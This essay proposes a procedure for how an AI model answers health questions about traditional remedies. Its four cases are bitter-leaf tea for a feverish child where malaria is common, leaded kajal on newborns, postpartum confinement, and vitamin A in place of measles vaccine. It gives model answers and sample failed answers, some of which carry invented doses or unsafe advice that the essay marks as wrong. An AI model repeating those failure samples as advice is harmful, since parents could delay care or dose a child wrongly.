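These steps are a proposal, not an established standard, and nobody seems to have tested them as a whole. They list what the assistant has to work out, but the answer need not follow their order. Some steps won't apply to a given question, and hardly any are needed when someone asks how to brew ginger tea for a cold. The user may never write back, so the answer has to be useful even if she ignores the assistant's questions.

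### Bitter-leaf tea for a child with a fever

Suppose that the three-year-old with a fever since last night lives where malaria is common, and her parent asks how much bitter-leaf tea she should drink. The assistant might answer:

> She needs a malaria test today, at a clinic or from a community health worker, because malaria can become dangerous fast at her age. She needs to go immediately if she has a fit, is hard to wake, can't drink, vomits everything or struggles to breathe. I can't give you a safe amount of bitter-leaf tea, because I know of no study in children this young, and it can't replace malaria medicine. If she has already had some, or any medicine, the health worker needs to know. Meanwhile, your grandmother can help by giving her plenty of small drinks and keeping her lightly covered. Once she's eating again, bitter-leaf soup is fine if she normally has it.

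The answer says "today" because WHO's *Global Malaria Programme* recommends testing before any treatment and starting treatment within 24 hours of the start of the fever. This child's fever began last night, so the 24 hours end tonight. Children under five account for three-quarters of malaria deaths in Africa, according to allAfrica's *Uganda*. The article also describes a 2026 study of 889 people in which survivors of two severe forms of childhood malaria scored lower in overall cognitive ability and maths 4 to 15 years later than children from the same communities who had not had either form. Poorer families may have had both more severe malaria and worse schools, so the disease may not explain the whole difference.

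Most of the danger signs come from WHO and UNICEF's *Caring for Sick Child in the Community* (2014), a training manual for community health workers. WHO also lists difficulty breathing as a sign of severe malaria. The manual tells workers not to give oral medicine to a child who is having fits, is unusually sleepy, can't drink or vomits everything. The same caution must apply to tea. The manual also tells workers to ask what might stop the family from going, such as the lack of a bus or a husband who is out in the fields. An assistant could ask this next if the parent hesitates.

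The evidence on the tea itself is thin. Aracil and Green (2019), in *Plants with antimalarial properties*, reviewed clinical trials of plants against malaria and found one trial of bitter leaf. In that trial, 33 Ugandans over 12 with uncomplicated malaria drank an infusion of the leaves, and there was no comparison group. After two weeks, 67 per cent had an "adequate clinical response". Under the definition Aracil and Green give for most of the trials, a patient whose fever had gone could count as a success even with parasites still in the blood.

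Sources disagree about how many patients cleared the parasites completely. Aracil and Green give 32 per cent of all patients, while *Ethnomedicinal plants used for malaria treatment in Rukungiri District, Western Uganda* gives 32 per cent of those who responded. The second version fits whole numbers of people, with 7 of 22 responders clearing the parasites. The parasites came back in 5 of those 7, which is the 71 per cent that both sources report. So only two of the 33 patients had cleared the parasites by day 14 and stayed clear until day 28. Aracil and Green say the standard drugs are around 95 per cent effective.

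They nevertheless call bitter leaf moderately effective and describe all the plants in their review as safe to use, though they admit that their background in herbal medicine may have made them too optimistic. Finding no serious harm in 33 people rules out only harms that affect more than about 1 user in 11. According to the Rukungiri paper, bitter leaf was highly toxic in preclinical tests, which are done before any trial in people. In a laboratory test described in *A review of efficacy and safety of Ugandan anti-malarial plants*, an extract made with water alone, as a tea is, needed three times the concentration of one made with acetone and water to have the same effect on malaria parasites.

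The model answer doesn't name a drug. WHO (2025) strongly recommends any of six artemisinin-based combinations for uncomplicated cases of the deadliest type of malaria, and the clinic will know which one the country uses. The parent also shouldn't treat a negative test as final if the fever continues, because some strains of the parasite have lost the gene for the protein that the most common rapid tests detect. WHO approved three new tests in April 2026 to address such problems.

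The fourth step has almost nothing to cover here, because whether to test a feverish three-year-old for malaria is not a matter of preference. An assistant that invented a choice to look respectful would create false balance. The fifth step is easier. According to *Awareness, knowledge and belief regarding bitter leaf use*, bitter leaf is also an everyday food in Nigeria, so the family can keep cooking with it.

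An answer that defers too much might read: "Bitter leaf is a trusted remedy across Africa. Half a cup twice a day is usual for a small child, and your grandmother will know if she needs more." The dose is invented, and the answer never mentions the test. Benchmarks can encourage such answers. Nimo and colleagues, for example, list bitter leaf as a remedy for "fever & malaria", though the Ugandan trial doesn't show that it works as well as a standard drug.

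An answer that fails in the opposite way might read: "There is no scientific evidence for bitter-leaf tea. Herbal remedies can be toxic, and you should never give them to a child without medical advice." The first sentence is false, and the rest gives the parent no danger signs and no deadline for seeking care. She may also decide not to mention the tea at the clinic.

If the child were six weeks old, the answer would be shorter. Any fever at that age is a reason to go to a health facility at once, and a baby that young should have only milk, not tea or water. WHO now has a recommendation on a malaria drug formulation for children under 5 kilograms, so the facility may have a treatment that suits her.

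### Kajal on a newborn's eyes

Kajal, kohl and surma are overlapping names for dark eye cosmetics that people wear from West Africa to South Asia. Some makers grind them from galena, a black lead ore, and chemists have found products that were more than half lead by weight. Other makers use soot, which contains little or no lead. Buyers can't see the difference, and labels are unreliable.

A trial of leaded kohl on babies would be unethical, so the evidence comes from observation. Doctors in several countries have found raised lead levels in the blood of babies whose families used it, and long-term studies link even low levels of lead to lower scores on intelligence tests. Old paint or water pipes may have contributed in some homes, but the kohl is still unsafe because lead from different sources adds up, and babies absorb a larger share of the lead they swallow than adults do.

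The grandmother's experience can't settle this question. A small loss of intelligence is invisible in one child, since nobody knows how he would have turned out without the lead. So the assistant can disagree with her about kajal without suggesting that she was careless:

> I wouldn't put it on your baby's eyes. Some kajal contains a lot of lead, and you can't tell which from the label. Babies rub their eyes and suck their fingers, and lead can harm a growing brain without making a baby look ill, so your mother-in-law would have had no way to notice. If she wants it as protection or a blessing, a dot of soot from an oil lamp behind the ear keeps the custom without the lead, but that's for the two of you to decide. Has anyone used kajal on the baby yet, perhaps for sticky eyes? If so, I'd show a doctor the pot and ask about a blood test for lead.

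The last question covers the first and third steps together. Families mostly use kajal for beauty or to ward off the evil eye, but some use it as a treatment. A newborn with red or discharging eyes needs to see a doctor that day.

In the earlier example of inductive risk, an assistant had to be more than 90 per cent sure that the tea was safe before saying so. Suppose the same threshold applies to kajal. If a dot behind the ear preserves most of what the family wanted, they lose much less from a false warning, and cutting that loss to a fifth raises the threshold to about 98 per cent. No one could be that confident about an unlabelled pot. A good substitute for a custom therefore justifies a firmer warning on the same evidence. A grandmother who believes that the line has to go around the eyes won't accept the dot and still loses a lot from a false warning, but the lead is a good enough reason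 to advise against the line even then.

A deferential assistant might write that kajal is a beautiful tradition, and that a thin line is fine as long as the person applying it has clean hands. This addresses hygiene but ignores lead, which is the greater danger. A lecturing assistant might call kajal a toxic superstition and tell the mother to set firm boundaries with her mother-in-law. That is roughly right about leaded kajal, but the two women may live together, and the mother-in-law may apply it when the mother is out.

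Suppose a woman asks about wearing kohl herself. The facts about lead are the same, but the risk is mostly hers. The assistant should tell her about the risk, mention that she can look for a brand with published laboratory tests, and accept her decision. If she is pregnant or breastfeeding, the lead can reach her baby, so the assistant should be firmer again.

### A month of rest after birth

Chinese families call the custom of resting after childbirth "doing the month", and families in South Asia, the Middle East and Latin America keep similar periods, often of about forty days. An assistant can't judge such a custom as a whole, because it combines separate practices.

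Some of these customs help. When relatives cook, clean and hold the baby, a new mother can sleep and heal. Study results conflict on whether the month protects her from depression, perhaps because researchers record whether a mother followed the custom but not whether she wanted to, and a month with a critical mother-in-law may be worse than a month alone.

Many of the other rules are harmless, such as eating warm food and ginger, wearing socks in summer and avoiding cold drinks. Leaving her hair unwashed is also harmless, but she still needs to wash her hands and keep any stitches clean. Some of these rules come from the belief that cold enters the body and causes aching joints years later, which has hardly been tested.

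A few versions of the custom carry risks. Blood clots are more common in the weeks after birth, and lying still for days raises the risk further. Doctors in China have reported heatstroke, sometimes fatal, in new mothers who stayed wrapped up in closed rooms in summer. Some families restrict water, fruit or vegetables, and some cook with enough rice wine to affect a breastfed baby. The custom can also keep a woman from her check-ups. WHO recommends one between the seventh and fourteenth day after birth, and the woman who asked the question is on day nine.

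A model answer would be:

> No, there's no medical need to stay indoors, and a walk outside is fine if you feel well. The rest and the help can do you good, though. If you keep the month, it's important to move around the house every day, drink plenty, keep the room from getting hot, and go to your check-ups, one of which is usually due about now. You need help at once if you have heavy bleeding, fever, chest pain, trouble breathing, a painful or swollen leg, a severe headache, or thoughts of harming yourself or the baby. You can choose how much of the custom to keep. Which parts do you like, and which feel hard? I can help you explain that to your family.

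She asked "Do I?", so the answer begins with "No". Nothing in her message suggests an emergency, so the danger signs can come in the middle. The answer ends with two questions that show her she can keep part of the custom. They also make it easier for her to say if she is under pressure, which the assistant shouldn't assume. Instead of asking whether the custom is replacing care, the answer plainly reminds her about check-ups, the care she is most likely to miss because of the month.

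An assistant might tell her, "Your family's wisdom has protected mothers for centuries, so stay in, keep warm and let them guide you." That answer would please many relatives, but it would leave her in a hot room with no idea which symptoms mean she should leave it. At the other extreme, an assistant might tell her that confinement is an outdated practice with no scientific basis, and that she should exercise and stand up to her family. If she took that advice, she might lose the people who are cooking her meals.

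The answer changes most if a remedy replaces a prescribed drug. Suppose she had a caesarean and her doctor prescribed daily injections to prevent clots, but she has stopped them because her family's herbal soup "moves the blood". The assistant should first tell her to call the maternity ward now, say how many injections she has missed and ask what to do. It should then discuss the soup. Cooks often add dang gui, a root that may strengthen the effect of blood-thinning drugs, so she should read the ingredients to the ward before having the soup alongside the injections. The assistant should leave the rest of the month until after that.

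### Vitamin A in place of the measles vaccine

The parent who distrusts the people "pushing" the measles vaccine asked whether it could wait until her son starts school. Suppose she adds that she gives him vitamin A every day to keep him safe until then.

She is partly right. Measles uses up the body's vitamin A, and a child who was already short of it is more likely to go blind or die. In trials, mostly in African hospitals, two large doses on consecutive days reduced deaths among children under two with measles, while a single dose made no clear difference. WHO recommends the two doses for every child with measles, with the amount set by age.

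Vitamin A probably helps most where children are deficient in it. Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026) reports an estimated 72,000 deaths among nearly 10 million people infected in 2025. That is about 7 deaths per 1,000 infections, more than twice the highest rate usually given for the United States. Poor nutrition and a lack of hospital care probably explain much of the difference. Vaccine coverage is also lowest in low-income countries, where 69 per cent of children receive a first dose, compared with 93 per cent in high-income countries.

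In places where many children lack vitamin A, trials of regular supplements have found fewer cases of measles among the children who took them. But there is no good evidence that extra vitamin A prevents measles in children who already get enough. Unlike the vaccine, it does not produce immunity to the virus.

Too much vitamin A is poisonous. The liver stores it, so a daily excess builds up and can cause vomiting, headaches and liver damage. During the 2025 outbreak in West Texas, a children's hospital in Lubbock reported abnormal liver tests in several unvaccinated children with measles whose families had given them vitamin A, in some cases to prevent the disease. Kennedy, the health secretary, had spoken favourably of vitamin A and cod liver oil during the outbreak, but nobody has shown how many families acted on what he said.

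> I wouldn't wait. Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97 children in 100, though it can cause a fever and, rarely, a fit. Vitamin A can't replace it. Doctors use vitamin A to treat measles, but there's no evidence that it stops a well-fed child from catching the disease, and too much can damage his liver. If he takes more than a children's multivitamin, I'd stop the extra vitamin A and call his doctor today. Eggs, carrots and greens are safe sources. I can go through the studies with you so you can check this for yourself. The decision is yours, but it also affects babies too young for the vaccine.

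The urgent danger is the supplement, which the boy is taking now. The assistant doesn't have to ask whether vitamin A replaces the vaccine, because the user has already said so. Because she is distrustful, the assistant mentions fits without being asked and doesn't rely on the CDC's authority. It has offered to go through the studies, so it has to follow through, which ChatGPT did not do in the University of Pennsylvania's test.

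This parent seems to want to look after her son herself and not be pushed. The assistant respects the first wish by suggesting food rich in vitamin A, and the second with its closing question. It can do both without agreeing that waiting is safe. By the earlier calculation, she gains nothing by postponing a vaccine she means to accept later.

The assistant would leave her son unprotected and possibly overdosed if it told her that she knows him best and that vitamin A is a natural way to support him while she decides. It would also fail if it lectured her that vitamin A is misinformation and that she should trust the scientists, because she could find WHO's advice on vitamin A for measles in a minute and see that the assistant was wrong about the one subject she had read about.

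A nearby outbreak changes the answer more than rewording could. Ross reports that in the Pennsylvania test, ChatGPT suggested a parent ask herself whether she wants her child unprotected during an active outbreak. That question rightly replaces the average risk with the local one. If the boy lives near an active outbreak, the answer should open with "call the clinic today". If he has already been near someone with measles, a vaccine dose within 72 hours of exposure may still prevent the illness or make it milder. If he has a fever and a rash, his parent should phone before taking him in, so that he doesn't infect others in the waiting room. Vitamin A is then worth asking about again, this time as a treatment whose dose the doctor decides.

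### Whether the procedure favours biomedicine

A healer might object that the whole procedure comes from clinical medicine. The first step is to check for danger signs listed in medical manuals, and the second is to find out what researchers have measured. The third is to check whether a practice replaces "care", a word that here excludes a grandmother's tea. Custom appears only at the end, as something to preserve if there is no medical objection. Every step uses biomedical standards to judge tradition, never the reverse. A family that thinks a child is ill because of a broken obligation to an ancestor would begin with the obligation, and the procedure has no step for that.

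The objection is also practical, since "Have her tested today" can be followed only if a test is within reach. Nimo and colleagues similarly write that defaulting to Western treatment isn't inherently wrong but may have limited practical value where traditional systems play a central role.

A developer should admit that part of this is correct. The procedure does put a child's survival before other goods, which is a value judgement. Most families share it, including nearly all those who use traditional remedies, because they give the tea to make the child well. Evidence has to come first for any claim about whether she will recover, whoever makes it. The family can also meet its obligation to the ancestor on the same day as the malaria test, and the assistant should say so if the family mentions the obligation.

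It is less fair to say the procedure favours remedies because of their origin. In these four cases, the assistant told one parent to stop high doses of a pharmacy supplement, and told a new mother that much of her family's custom was good for her. The malaria drugs it relies on exist because chemists tested a plant named in a Chinese handbook.

The answer would also have been different for another plant, Mexican poppy (*Argemone mexicana*). Aracil and Green describe a randomised trial in Mali that tested a decoction of it, with 298 patients whom a traditional healer had diagnosed with malaria. After 28 days, 89 per cent of those who drank it had needed no second treatment, compared with 95 per cent of those on an artemisinin combination. Some of the patients may not have had malaria at all, which would make both treatments look more effective than they are. Even so, the assistant could reasonably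 tell an adult with no drugs within a day's walk that the decoction is a fair second choice. It shouldn't say the same to the parent of an infant, because in an earlier study without a comparison group, babies under one did much worse on the decoction than older patients.

The steps can also change in response to the people who use them. Women who have kept the month could decide which question an answer opens with, and traders could correct plant names. The review of Ugandan plants lists seven local names for bitter leaf in that country alone. A community might want the fifth step to come first, so that an answer begins with the grandmother and then turns to the test. That would be reasonable for kajal or the month indoors, where a delay of a few sentences does no harm, but the danger signs have to stay at the top for a child who is hard to wake.
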